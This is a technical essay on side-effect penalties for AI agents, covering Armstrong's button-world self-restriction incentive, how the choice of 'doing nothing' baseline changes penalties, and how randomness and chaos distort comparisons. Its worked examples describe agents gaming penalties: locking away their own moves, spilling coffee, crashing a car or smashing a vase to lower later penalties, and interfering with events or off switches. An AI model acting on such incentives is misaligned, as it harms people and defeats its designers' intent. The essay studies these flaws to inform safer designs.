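As of late 2026, there appears to be no published experiment on any of the four proposals. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested their future-task reward in gridworlds, using inaction from the start as the baseline. None of these gridworlds gave the agent a finished task to undo or rewarded it for keeping a task finished. The closest later work, *All's Well That Ends Well*, tests a different penalty.

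Later researchers have mostly not pursued the question. In November 2026, Marklund and colleagues described the baselines used in research on side effects, and the examples they cited dated from 2017 to 2020.

Existing methods would be enough for a basic test. A single gridworld could contain a door the agent has to close behind it, a vase it has to take off a belt, and a dish of sushi it should leave alone, and the run could continue long after the agent has earned its reward. Adding an off switch would show whether continuing reward makes the agent resist shutdown. A second task with many small rewards would show how the restarted baseline behaves when rewards are not sparse.

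## Incentives for an agent to restrict its own future choices

The proposals for protecting a finished task all assume that the agent's set of moves stays fixed, but an agent may be able to change that set, for example by locking itself out of a room. In 2020, Stuart Armstrong argued that side-effect penalties can give an agent a reason to limit now what it can do later. He first presented this as a flaw in the stepwise inaction baseline, then traced it to how the common deviation measures work.

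### Plans that change over time

An agent is time-inconsistent if it makes a plan and later prefers a different one without having learned anything new. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a human example. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day.

Suppose an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 1/2 point now, 2/3 next turn, 3/4 the turn after that, and so on. If the agent cares only about the present turn and the next, it always prefers to wait one more turn, so it never collects anything.

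Geometric discounting, the usual discounting by γᵏ, doesn't cause such reversals. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans stay consistent exactly when the weights it later gives to future rewards are its original weights multiplied by a constant. Under geometric discounting, every future reward's weight grows by the same factor, 1/γ, with each step, so the ranking of plans never changes. Work on side effects normally uses geometric discounting, so any inconsistency has to come from the penalty.

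Armstrong worries mainly that others can exploit time-inconsistent agents, taking reward from them and giving them nothing useful in return. Such agents are also harder to predict. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that such an AI might try to constrain its future self, and urges programmers to choose time-consistent preferences where they can.

### A robot between two buttons

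Armstrong's example is a gridworld with a blue button and a red button. The robot can move north, east, south or west, or do nothing. It earns *r* points the first time it stands on the blue button. The penalty uses attainable utility with a single auxiliary function, which gives *p* points the first time the robot stands on the red button. These points don't count toward the robot's reward, but the penalty depends on how easily the robot could earn them.

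When the robot is *n* steps from the red button, the button is worth *p*γⁿ on the auxiliary function. The robot loses *p*|γⁿ − γᵐ| points if it moves from *n* to *m* steps away.

The robot starts seven steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red one, then ends seven steps from it. On the way in, the four penalties add up to *p*(γ³ − γ⁷), and on the way out they add up to the same amount again. The direct route therefore brings

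*r*γ⁸ − 2*p*(γ³ − γ⁷)

The alternative is a 46-step detour whose distance from the red button ranges from seven to 30 steps. It yields *r*γ⁴⁶ − 2*p*(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).

As a third option, Armstrong then lets the robot instantly make itself unable to go south for the next *n* turns. The red button is three squares south of the middle of the direct route, so the robot can now reach it soonest by standing above it until the *n* turns have passed and then taking three steps south. That takes *n* + 3 turns, so the robot receives a single penalty of *p*(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³). It can then take the direct route without further penalty, because the earliest time at which it could press the red button is the same whether it walks or waits.

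With γ = 0.9, *r* = 200 and *p* = 100, the results are:

| What the robot does | Discounted reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the direct route | 86.1 | 50.1 | 36.0 |
| Takes the detour | 1.6 | 87.2 | −85.6 |
| Gives up going south for 31 turns, then takes the direct route | 86.1 | 45.0 | 41.0 |
| Gives up going south for 12 turns, then takes the direct route | 86.1 | 27.2 | 58.9 |

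The robot does best by restricting itself. With the 12-turn restriction, it scores almost 23 points more than it would by taking the direct route without one, so it would give up nearly that many points to be locked out of a move it never meant to use.

Armstrong chose restrictions of more than 30 turns and wrote that they beat both routes. This isn't true for every discount factor. When γ is above about 0.91, even a 31-turn restriction costs more than the direct route does. But the restriction needs to last only 12 turns, which is enough for the eight steps to the blue button and four steps back. With *x* = γ⁴, the 12-turn restriction saves

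*p*γ³(1 − *x*)²(2 + *x*)

compared with the plain direct route, and this is positive for every γ between 0 and 1. Armstrong's sums leave later penalties undiscounted, but discounting them doesn't reverse the result. The example therefore works, although the detour adds little to it. The detour has a smaller penalty than the direct route only when γ is below about 0.84, and a reward 46 steps away is then almost worthless.

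As Armstrong notes, this robot restricts only its counterfactual actions, the ones it is assumed to take in pursuit of the red button when the penalty is calculated. It would never go south even if it could, whereas people who commit themselves in advance usually do so because they expect to be tempted.

### The same incentive under the other baselines

Nothing in this gridworld moves unless the robot does, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. In both, the robot is still seven steps from the red button. When the actual robot is *n* steps away, it loses *p*|γ⁷ − γⁿ| points per step. Armstrong points out that it could avoid much of this penalty by making sure it can't reach the red button in fewer than seven turns.

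Suppose the robot can bind itself to give four turns' notice before going south. At the start, this would not delay it from reaching the red button, because it needs four turns to get above the button anyway, then three to go south. Halfway along the direct route, it would have to wait four turns before taking the three steps south, for the same total of seven. The red button stays exactly seven turns away for the whole walk, so the penalty is zero under all three baselines.

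The value of this rule depends on how the deviation measure treats gains. The table gives the points the robot loses on the direct route, with γ and *p* as before:

| Penalty | No restriction | With four turns' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state or inaction, absolute changes | 93.7 | 0 |
| Starting state or inaction, decreases only | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, absolute changes | 50.1 | 0 |
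| Stepwise inaction, decreases only | 25.1 | 0 |

With absolute changes, the incentive is stronger under the older baselines than under stepwise inaction. Without the rule, the robot would lose 93.7 points to earn 86.1, so it would stay where it is.

If the penalty counts only decreases, the older baselines give the robot no reason to restrict itself. Giving up moves can only lower what it can achieve, which can never reduce a penalty for losses when the comparison value is fixed. Under stepwise inaction, the comparison value changes. As the robot approaches the red button, its better position becomes part of the next baseline, so it loses points if it then walks away. The four-turn rule prevents this penalty by keeping the robot from gaining the better position.

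### Where the inconsistency comes from

Armstrong considered two explanations in a follow-up. One was that the stepwise baseline resets every turn, so the agent is always measuring itself against a new baseline. The other was that the penalty contains an optimization over everything the agent could do.

To separate the two, Armstrong wrote the penalty as a function

f(μ, A, *s*ₜ, *s*′ₜ)

where μ is the environment, A is the set of actions available to the agent, *s*ₜ is the actual state and *s*′ₜ is the baseline state. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, nothing the agent does affects *s*′ₜ. If f also doesn't depend on A, the penalty at each time step depends only on the actual state. It is then an ordinary reward, and the agent gains nothing by limiting itself for its own sake.

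With stepwise inaction, the baseline state *s*′ₜ follows from the previous state *s*ₜ₋₁, so the penalty depends on two successive states, which is also common in reinforcement learning. If f doesn't depend on A, the agent is again consistent even though the baseline resets at every turn, which shows that resetting doesn't itself cause inconsistency.

The incentive arises because these penalties depend on A, the set of actions available to the agent. Attainable utility and relative reachability both take a maximum over policies built from the actions in A. Removing an action can lower that maximum even if the agent's actual policy never uses that action. A penalty that counts broken vases takes no such maximum, so giving up an action doesn't change the count. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, weaker models rate a proposed code fix, and their ratings also don't depend on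 what else the coding agent could do later.

### Whether the agent is really inconsistent

One commenter on Armstrong's argument objected that attainable utility produces a penalty that depends only on the current state and action, so an agent maximizing such a reward should be time-consistent. The commenter attributed the agent's inconsistency to Armstrong treating self-restriction as outside the modelled environment, even though it affects the penalty. If the model included it, the state would need an extra variable recording whether the robot can go south. The penalty would depend on that variable, which is undesirable, but the agent would be consistent.

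Armstrong had reached a similar conclusion. One can describe the restricted robot as having fewer actions, or as being in a different state where "go south" has the same effect as doing nothing. Under the second description, the robot only wants to put its future self in a state where going south is impossible, and never wants to overrule it. The two descriptions are almost equivalent mathematically, and the robot does the same thing under both.

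Economists have a model in which this combination is normal. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a person who wants a vegetarian lunch but will crave a hamburger if the menu has one. Each dish *x* has a value u(*x*), which ranks the dishes when there is no temptation, and a strength of temptation v(*x*). A menu is worth

max(u + v) − max(v)

with both maxima taken over the dishes on it. Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, and v is 0 and 5. A menu with both is worth 10 − 5 = 5, and a menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10. The person orders the vegetarian dish either way, but would give up as much as 5 to eat at a restaurant without hamburgers. Gul and Pesendorfer stress that this person's preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime, so there is no dynamic inconsistency.

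The robot resembles this diner more than it resembles the people who change their minds about $100. Removing the most tempting dish lowers the second term of the formula, just as removing the best policy for the red button can lower the penalty. A robot whose model includes the lock is consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's definition, since it plans to lock itself and then does so. "Time-inconsistent" may therefore be the wrong name for the problem, but the robot still spends effort on disabling itself.

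Another commenter argued that the incentive depends on what calculates the penalty. If a program outside the agent always assumes the full set of moves, the agent gains nothing by restricting its own choices. But if the program takes restrictions into account, the agent must have some way of signalling them, and it could use the same channel to promise that it will only ever follow the policy with the smallest penalty. If the program accepted this promise, it would leave every other policy out of its calculation, and the agent would avoid the penalty just by making the promise.

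Self-imposed restrictions are harder to ignore when they are physical. The same commenter gave the example of an agent that breaks its own legs. A program that still counts walking among the agent's abilities no longer accurately describes what the agent can reach, and an agent that learns its auxiliary values by trial and error would find out that it can't walk.

### Consequences for the choice of baseline

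Armstrong's diagnosis means that designers can't remove the incentive simply by replacing stepwise inaction with an older baseline. When the penalty covers absolute changes, all three baselines reward self-restriction in the button world. Penalizing absolute changes also discourages an agent from disabling its off switch, so penalizing only decreases would give up that protection.

The baseline does matter when the restriction is temporary. Suppose the robot gives up going south for five turns, walks four steps east and waits one turn. It is now three steps from the red button and can use all its moves again. Under stepwise inaction with absolute changes, it has lost only *p*(γ⁷ − γ⁸), or 4.8 points, compared with 25.1 for walking there without the restriction. The robot's prospects improve when the restriction ends, but they improve just as much after a no-op, so the change adds no penalty.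 Under the other two baselines, the robot loses 25.1 points for every step it remains there with its moves restored.

Inaction rollouts can close part of this gap. If the penalty compares the two simulated futures after more than five further steps of waiting, the restriction has expired in both, and the penalty again reflects how close the robot is to the red button. The robot can respond with a restriction that outlasts the rollout, but then it has to wait longer before it can go south.

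Some participants in the discussion thought self-restriction was not always bad. An agent that gives up general abilities and keeps only those its task requires may be safer than one that gains power of every kind. This argument is more persuasive for a permanent restriction than for one that expires as soon as the agent has avoided the penalty. Even a permanent restriction could cause harm if people later need the agent to do something it can no longer do.

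A designer could instead measure changes in the world without referring to the agent's abilities, but someone then has to decide which changes count. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that has slightly unbalanced the Earth and expects the planets' orbits to shift noticeably within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Measures based on the agent's abilities avoid some of the need to list what matters, but Naiff and Goel also note that they can miss the abilities of other agents that the original agent sets up.

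None of the 2019 gridworld experiments let an agent give up some of its moves and carry on with its task, so they don't show how often trained agents would restrict themselves. Even the penalties that passed every test may give agents an incentive to do so.

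## Defining what doing nothing means

Armstrong's robot lowered its penalty by changing its own set of moves. A designer can change the penalty just as much by choosing which move counts as doing nothing. Both inaction baselines, and the rollouts that go with them, depend on I(*s*), the state that follows *s* when the agent takes the no-op. Gridworlds come with a no-op, but for a car, a robot arm or a text assistant, the designer has to choose one.

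In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues defined the no-op as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that in many settings it may not be obvious how to set the default policy, and left the choice to future work.

### One car, six ways of doing nothing

The available answers can differ widely even for a single moment. Suppose an agent is steering a car along a main road:

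| What "doing nothing" means | What the car does in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever deployed the agent | A person is driving it, or it is still parked |
| The agent is off for one step | It rolls on with nobody steering |
| A designated no-op, such as "leave the controls as they are" | It keeps its speed and angle until the road bends |
| An empty output, if the agent steers by written commands | It does whatever the receiving software does when no command arrives |
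| A hand-written safe policy | It follows the lane, or slows down and pulls over |
| The agent hands control to a person | It depends on whether the person is ready |

Even definitions of doing nothing as similar as switching off and holding still can lead to opposite penalties. In the earlier example of a vase dropped from a high building, a robot that did nothing kept its grip. But if the gripper needs power to stay closed, a robot that is switched off drops the vase.

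Let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks, and let γ = 0.9. The penalty uses stepwise inaction with rollouts and counts only decreases in V. As before, the vase breaks two steps after the step in which it leaves the gripper.

| Action | Penalty if the no-op is "hold still" | Penalty if the no-op is "switched off" |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the vase off the windowsill and holds it over the street | 0 | 0.73 |
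| Lets go | 0.81 | 0 |

If the no-op is "switched off", the robot loses points for lifting the vase, because the vase would then fall if the power failed. Once it is holding the vase, it loses no points for letting go. If the penalty counts absolute changes, the robot loses about 0.08 points for each step it keeps holding the vase, so it would score higher by letting go.

Penalizing the lift makes sense if somebody might really switch the robot off. Not penalizing the drop makes no sense under any circumstances.

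### Never deployed or present but idle

An agent that was never deployed and an agent that stands idle both take no actions, but people behave differently in the two cases. Suppose a hospital robot is meant to take medicine to 20 patients but misses five of them. If the hospital had never bought the robot, nurses would have done the round and reached everyone. If the robot had been present but idle, the nurses would have assumed it was working, and no patient would have received medicine until somebody noticed.

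Five patients are worse off than they would be in a hospital with no robot. If the comparison is instead with a hospital whose robot is idle, no patients are worse off and 15 are better off. A penalty that counts only decreases would therefore include the five missed patients under the first definition and nothing under the second.

The stepwise baseline can't express "never deployed" at all, because every new copy already contains the robot and the nurses who rely on it.

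The model that Marklund and colleagues use to define catastrophic performance shows how large the gap can be. The state of the world is a square on a 48-by-48 grid, and the reward is highest near one favoured square. If nobody deploys an agent, people move the state one square closer to the favoured one in 80% of time steps. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from how good the starting square is and 3.7 from the improvements people later make.

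A deployed agent in this model has five moves, one of which is "stay". Because the agent's moves replace those of the people, an agent that always stayed would keep the world on its starting square and earn only 4.1. That is nearly halfway from the baseline value down to 0, the value here of a world unrelated to human preferences. Few real agents would replace people's actions so completely, but the hospital robot has the same effect on a smaller scale.

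The baseline can also be an action that the agent cannot take. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies an assistant that can disable its off switch and act, wait for a human's decision, or shut itself down. None of these is a no-op, so the penalty measures impact against a "symbolic inaction" that leaves the world exactly as it is and that the assistant can't choose.

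A frozen reference compares the outcome with the moment before the action, so in a world that changes by itself, the assistant would again have a reason to interfere with those changes. The reference also leaves out the human's reply, so a shutdown could count as impact. Nayebi gives the assistant a separate reward for waiting for the human, and this reward outweighs the impact penalty, so the assistant waits anyway.

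### When the no-op is a crash

Krakovna and colleagues pointed out a problem with their no-op in the 2018 paper. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any point leads to a crash. The stepwise baseline therefore already includes a wrecked car and spilt coffee, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

With some deviation measures, the agent even has a reason to spill it. Let V be 1 while the coffee is in the cup and 0 once it has spilt, and suppose that a single no-op is enough to crash the car. These are the points the agent loses for the coffee at each step, with γ = 0.9:

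| Penalty | Keeps the coffee in the cup | Has spilt the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Decreases only | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute changes, no rollouts | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute changes, with rollouts | 0.1 | 0 |

If the penalty counts absolute changes, a careful driver loses points at every step because the coffee is still in the cup when it would have spilt by default. Over 100 steps with rollouts, the loss adds up to 10 points before weighting. The agent can avoid it by tipping the cup over at the start.

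The inaction baseline doesn't have this problem if the agent began with the car parked at home, because in the copy the car never left. But Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. If the agent does nothing from the start, the car crashes, so the copy contains a wreck for the rest of the run.

An agent whose penalty is measured against that wreck can damage the car or injure its passengers without losing points, as long as it does no more harm than the crash would have. If the penalty counts absolute changes, the agent loses points at every step because the passengers are unhurt. As with the rescued vase, the agent could collect its reward for arriving and then crash the car to reduce later penalties.

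### How people judge another driver

Rohin Shah, first author of *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, and Victoria Krakovna ran into the same ambiguity when they discussed what people mean by impact. Suppose the driver ahead of you keeps to the speed limit, and you arrive two minutes later than you would have on an empty road. Their discussion contained three possible comparisons:

- If doing nothing means falling asleep at the wheel, the other driver may have saved you from a collision by staying awake.
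- If it means never leaving the garage, the other driver made you two minutes late.
- If the comparison is with what you expected, the other driver had no impact on you, because you expected traffic.

Krakovna preferred to define doing nothing as staying in the garage. Shah replied that it isn't clear when a person's inaction should begin. Reinforcement learning has an obvious starting point, the beginning of an episode, but a human life isn't divided into episodes, and Shah thought AI research would probably stop relying on them too. Also, if nobody ever left the garage, the roads would always be empty. Compared with that baseline, you would feel an impact whenever traffic kept you from driving at 120 miles an hour, which seems wrong.

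Shah favoured the comparison with expectations, but only as an account of how people think, not as a way to compute a penalty. Krakovna objected that expectations are hard to elicit and may not be well defined. A person surprised by someone's behaviour may also feel that they should have expected it. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to turn expectations into code and suggested that there may be no natural baseline.

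I find the garage more useful for a machine than for a person, because a machine usually has a date when someone first switched it on.

### What happens by default, or what would be safe

Researchers also disagree about what the default is for. Krakovna and colleagues use it only to filter out changes the agent didn't cause, so it doesn't have to be safe or achieve anything. Lindner and colleagues want the default to be a safe policy that keeps the agent from harming itself or its surroundings.

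The two views may agree about the car that the agent takes over at speed. If nobody had deployed the agent, the human would have kept driving and the car wouldn't have crashed. The baseline includes the crash only if "default" means that the agent takes the wheel and then does nothing.

A baseline in which the agent is absent and one in which it follows a safe policy give different results when the world without the agent is dangerous. Suppose a person faints while driving an ordinary car with an emergency braking agent on board. Without the agent, the car crashes, so on Krakovna and colleagues' view the crash is not a side effect, and an agent that fails to brake receives no penalty. If the baseline is a safe policy that brakes, the same agent is penalized for the crash.

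With a safe baseline, the penalty therefore pushes the agent to help. The 2020 proof about interference holds for any default policy in a world without chance events, including policies that are far from idle. If the default policy catches falling vases, no other policy can score higher when the agent has no task. The agent then has a reason to catch vases without being asked, and the formal definition doesn't count this as interference.

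Adam Shimi, who asked whether an impact measure should also evaluate its baseline, thought a default in which someone dies feels different from one in which nobody does. Krakovna replied that impact measures don't judge what should happen, because that usually takes human input about the particular environment. She also suspected that the intuition came partly from the word "killing", which implies responsibility, and asked whether the question would still arise if one spoke instead of someone dying while the agent does nothing.

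Rewording the question helps with the driver who faints, since the agent's presence made no difference to the danger, but not with the hospital robot. When the robot does nothing, the patients go without medicine because the nurses were counting on the robot.

### Replacing the no-op with a better policy

For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggested a default policy of following the road. In the baseline, the car is then still on the road and the coffee is still in the cup. Spilling the coffee incurs a penalty of 1, and careful driving incurs none, whether or not the penalty counts gains. But they add that such a policy is hard to define independently of the task.

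The default policy is also hard to keep simple. A rule that follows the road without braking would still hit the pedestrian at the red light, but one that handles lights, pedestrians and junctions is already most of a self-driving system. Pulling over seems simpler, but if the penalty uses absolute changes, the car would be penalized at every step of ordinary driving for not pulling over. Lindner and colleagues say experts can sometimes design a safe policy by hand, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider the problem unsolved for tasks that need continuous control, and think it has to be solved before anyone can use impact penalties there.

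Alexander Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the no-op at every step. This policy would capture what normally happens, and the main agent would in effect be improving on it. This avoids writing rules by hand, but the result depends on what the simple policy learns to do. A policy trained to get from point A to point B as fast as possible walks through the vase, so the broken vase becomes part of the baseline and the main agent can break it without penalty. The simple policy would have to learn ordinary conduct without learning the shortcuts that the penalty is supposed to prevent.

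Random actions need no training, and researchers often use them as a zero point when they score game-playing agents. Marklund and colleagues observe that an agent acting at random in the video game Minecraft would hardly change the world, so it would do only slightly worse than no agent at all. Random actions could be disastrous elsewhere, such as when driving a car on a winding road.

The agent can also learn from experience what its no-op does, as in the 2020 gridworld experiments. An agent driving a car would have to crash to learn that doing nothing causes a crash. Until then, it would assume that doing nothing keeps the car on the road and the coffee in the cup. This prediction is false, but it gives a more useful penalty for spilt coffee than the correct prediction that the car crashes. Learning can improve the agent's prediction of what follows from the no-op, but it can't establish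 whether the designer chose a sensible one.

Handing control to a person avoids several of these difficulties. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for agents that can delegate to a human at every time step. The baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. In the case of the car taken over at speed, the human keeps driving, which is reasonably safe and is what would have happened without the agent.

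Kosoy's baseline is a level of performance, so using it requires knowing what people want. Comparing states instead would require a model of what the person would do, which is much harder to build than a model of a conveyor belt. The person must also be able to take over. Someone who has been reading while the car drove itself isn't in the same position to drive as someone who has been driving all along, so handing control to a person in the middle of a journey differs from never deploying the agent.

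### Defaults for agents that work with text and software

An empty reply from a text assistant can have effects of its own, just as an idle robot can, even though it looks like an obvious no-op. A person who asks a question and gets a blank answer may ask again, look elsewhere or conclude that the system is broken. If another program is waiting for the reply, it may try again or stop.

Recent work has mostly used defaults that do something. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the baseline can be a designated no-op, the action with the lowest known harm, or the action on which the overseers' ratings vary least. One experiment uses text-based adventure games that offer the player about five options at a time, none of which is "do nothing". The baseline in each state is the option with the fewest ethical violations, such as deception or theft, according to a language model.

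An agent that always chose this baseline in one of the games still earned an average reward of 35, compared with 54 for an agent without oversight. In the experiment with software problems, always choosing the minimal attempt solved 12% of them and always choosing the most thorough attempt solved 29%, while doing nothing would have solved none. One advantage of defaults like these over inaction is that the agent doesn't lose points for task effects that the default would also have produced.

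The method's guarantee assumes that the baseline is harmless. In the games, this is true by definition, because the loss counts only violations beyond the minimum among the available options. If every option involves at least two violations, an option with exactly two counts as harmless. The paper acknowledges that specifying or learning a baseline is not trivial in some domains.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* uses its no-op only to decide which actions an insurer should price. The price itself comes from a comparison with a "safe default" that serves the same intention but commits the agent to less:

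| What the agent intends to do | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Send an email | Save a draft |
| Execute a trade | Make a simulated trade |
| Pay an invoice | Prepare the payment for approval |
| Delete a database table | Record the proposed deletion without carrying it out |

The charge is the risk of loss if the agent acts minus the risk if it takes the safe default, with a minimum of zero. The insurance contract fixes the safe defaults in advance. If paying an invoice carries a risk worth $30 and the safe default, preparing it for approval, carries a risk worth $5, the charge is $25. An operator who could choose the default after seeing the charge could name an alternative with a risk of $28 and pay only $2.

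The same concern applies to any penalty whose default the agent can influence. It is also a reason to prefer simple defaults that people can check beforehand over a trained policy whose behaviour nobody has fully examined.

### Default actions in accounts of harm

Philosophers and computer scientists who try to define harm also have to choose a baseline. On the most widely accepted definition, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off had the agent not performed it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) formalizes this definition, but compares the action with a chosen default action or policy, which need not be inaction. The default might be a placebo for a medicine, or standard clinical practice for a negligent medical decision.

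With a default action *ā*, the harm done by action *a* is the expected value of

max(0, U(*ā*) − U(*a*))

where U is how well off the person is after each action. This has the same form as a penalty that counts only decreases, with a person's welfare in place of the agent's options. The agent then maximizes U minus λ times the harm, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm.

"Counterfactual Harm" uses the example of a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, but treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered without it. These people make up 10% of all patients (0.5 × 0.2).

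The ranking changes with the default. The table gives the share of patients harmed if standard care is treatment 1, assuming that patients' responses to the two treatments are independent of each other and of whether they would have recovered untreated:

| What the doctor does | Harmed, compared with no treatment | Harmed, compared with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no treatment | 0% | 30% |
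| Gives treatment 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Gives treatment 2 | 10% | 16% |

If the default is no treatment, a doctor who withholds treatment harms nobody. If the default is treatment 1, withholding treatment does more harm than giving treatment 2.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that on such a definition the default action can never cause harm. They imagine a doctor who prescribes a medicine to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If prescribing the medicine was the default, the formula gives zero harm, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient. A side-effect penalty with a stepwise baseline is also always zero for the default action.

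Beckers and colleagues instead use a default utility, a level of welfare below which an outcome can count as harm. An action harms a person if it leads to an outcome below that level and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. They don't give a general rule for setting the level. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip. This is close to Shah's idea of judging impact by what people expected.

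Their main example is another driving case. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it within eight seconds unless it changes course. The system gives its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, which is too long, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the stationary car.

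If the default action is to do nothing, the car has benefited Bob by 0.5 and done no harm, but if the default utility is 1, the car has harmed him. Their definition of causation allows one to hold fixed the fact that the car never hit the stationary one, in which case Bob would have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence. But the car has not "strictly" harmed him, because the actual result of doing nothing would have been worse, so the manufacturer can admit the harm and still defend the decision.

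Bob believes he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes an alert as a third option, the car has strictly harmed him. Under this definition, Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which alternatives to consider, and the definition doesn't settle which of them is right.

This approach separates two functions that a single baseline state serves in a side-effect penalty. The alternative action helps establish what the agent caused, which is how Krakovna and colleagues use the default. The default utility sets an acceptable standard, which is closer to what Lindner and colleagues want. On the winding road, spilling hot coffee on a passenger would count as harm even though a no-op would have crashed the car, because the agent could have steered without spilling it and a passenger can expect not to be scalded. But this requires someone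 to specify the passenger's utility, the acceptable level and the alternatives, both for coffee and for everything else the agent might disturb.

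## Randomness and chaos in the comparison

Even after a designer has defined "doing nothing", the default policy leads to a single comparison world only if nothing happens by chance. Krakovna and colleagues assume this determinism in their proof that an inaction baseline creates no interference incentive.

### A visitor who sometimes breaks the vase

To illustrate the difficulty, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that stands idle in a room. A visitor walks in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere with the visitor in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

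If the designer simulates the copy of the world separately, whether the vase breaks in the copy is independent of whether the visitor breaks it in the real room. The vase breaks only in the real room 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9) and only in the copy another 9%, so the two worlds differ 18% of the time, although the agent did nothing in either. With the inaction baseline, the agent also loses points at every step after a mismatch, because a broken vase stays broken.

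The agent can reduce this penalty by interfering to make the more likely outcome certain. If it guards the vase, only the copy's vase can break, and the worlds differ 10% of the time instead of 18%. If the penalty counts only decreases, guarding the vase lowers it from 9% to zero. If a clumsier visitor breaks the vase 60% of the time and the penalty counts absolute changes, the agent can lower its penalty by smashing the vase itself. It would then differ from the copy 40% of the time, compared with 48% if it did nothing.

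The future-task reward has the same weakness, because its algorithm samples the next states of the real world and the copy separately. For a task that needs the vase, the agent gets credit only if the vase is whole in both worlds. That happens 81% of the time if the agent stays idle and 90% if it guards the vase.

Comparing the real room with an average of all possible copies doesn't help. In the average copy, the vase counts as 90% whole, so the idle agent loses 0.1 when the real vase survives and 0.9 when it breaks, which again averages 0.18.

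### Giving both worlds the same luck

Krakovna and colleagues would rather compare the agent with one specific alternative, in which it is already settled whether the visitor stumbles. This is easy in a simulator, which produces its chance events from a starting number called the random seed. Running both worlds from the same seed makes the visitor stumble in both or in neither, so an idle agent gets no penalty. An agent that guards the vase still differs from the copy 10% of the time, and one that breaks it differs 90% of the time.

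Once the seed is fixed, nothing in the run is left to chance, so the no-interference proof applies to each seed separately. Krakovna and colleagues suggest refining the definition of interference so that an incentive exists if, given the seed, some policy scores better than the default when there is no task. They add that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) also uses fixed seeds to study how agents cope with changed conditions, because a simulator can show a run both with and without an intervention, whereas only one of the two happens in the real world.

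Even in a simulator, the same event can get different random numbers in the two worlds. If the agent greets the visitor and the reply uses one extra random number, every later event in that world gets a different number from its counterpart in the copy. The designer can prevent this by tying each number to a particular event. The causal models that Richens and colleagues use to define harm work this way. Each variable is a fixed function of its causes and its own noise term, and to find out what would have happened, one changes the action and keeps the noise the same. But this requires knowing the functions, and they can't be worked out from records of outcomes, because nobody observes the same visit both with and without the agent's interference.

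### When every action changes the weather

Sharing the random events doesn't help when the world is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow into large ones even if nothing happens by chance. In the familiar example, which Palmer (2024) repeats in *Physics Today*, a butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil and sets off a tornado in Texas a week later. A robot moving its arm displaces more air than a butterfly. Naiff and Goel describe a longer chain of effects in which lifting a finger alters the weather, the weather delays a conception by a few seconds, and a different person is born.

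Lindner and colleagues describe what this does to a penalized agent. Suppose a task is worth 10 points, walking around a vase costs half a point in lost time, and a broken vase is a deviation of 1. Any action at all also changes the weather, which is a deviation of 100. With β as the weight, the totals are:

| What the agent does | Ignoring the weather | Counting the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
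| The task, walking around the vase | 9.5 | 9.5 − 100β |
| The task, walking through the vase | 10 − β | 10 − 101β |

If the penalty excludes the weather, any weight β above 0.5 protects the vase. If it includes the weather, no β makes the agent do the task carefully. The agent does nothing unless β is below about 0.1, and at such a low weight it breaks the vase, because doing so saves 0.5 points and adds a penalty of less than 0.1.

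Lindner and colleagues note that the problem is serious only when the world is sensitive to typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for almost any task. If only firing a weapon had chaotic effects, a penalty that stopped the agent from firing would do little harm.

The deviation may also reach its maximum whatever the agent does, as it does in a measure that only counts how many particles have moved. Every action then gets the same penalty, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another. In *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, Daniel Filan imagines an AI that has to cool a data centre. It could run the cooling system or bring on an ice age, which would cool the data centre more efficiently and rearrange the air molecules no more than ordinary cooling does.

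### Why better prediction makes this worse

A weak agent may not know that its movements affect the weather. Its model then predicts the same weather in both worlds, so the weather adds nothing to the penalty and the agent appears to behave sensibly. As its model improves, the agent learns that each of its actions changes almost everything else.

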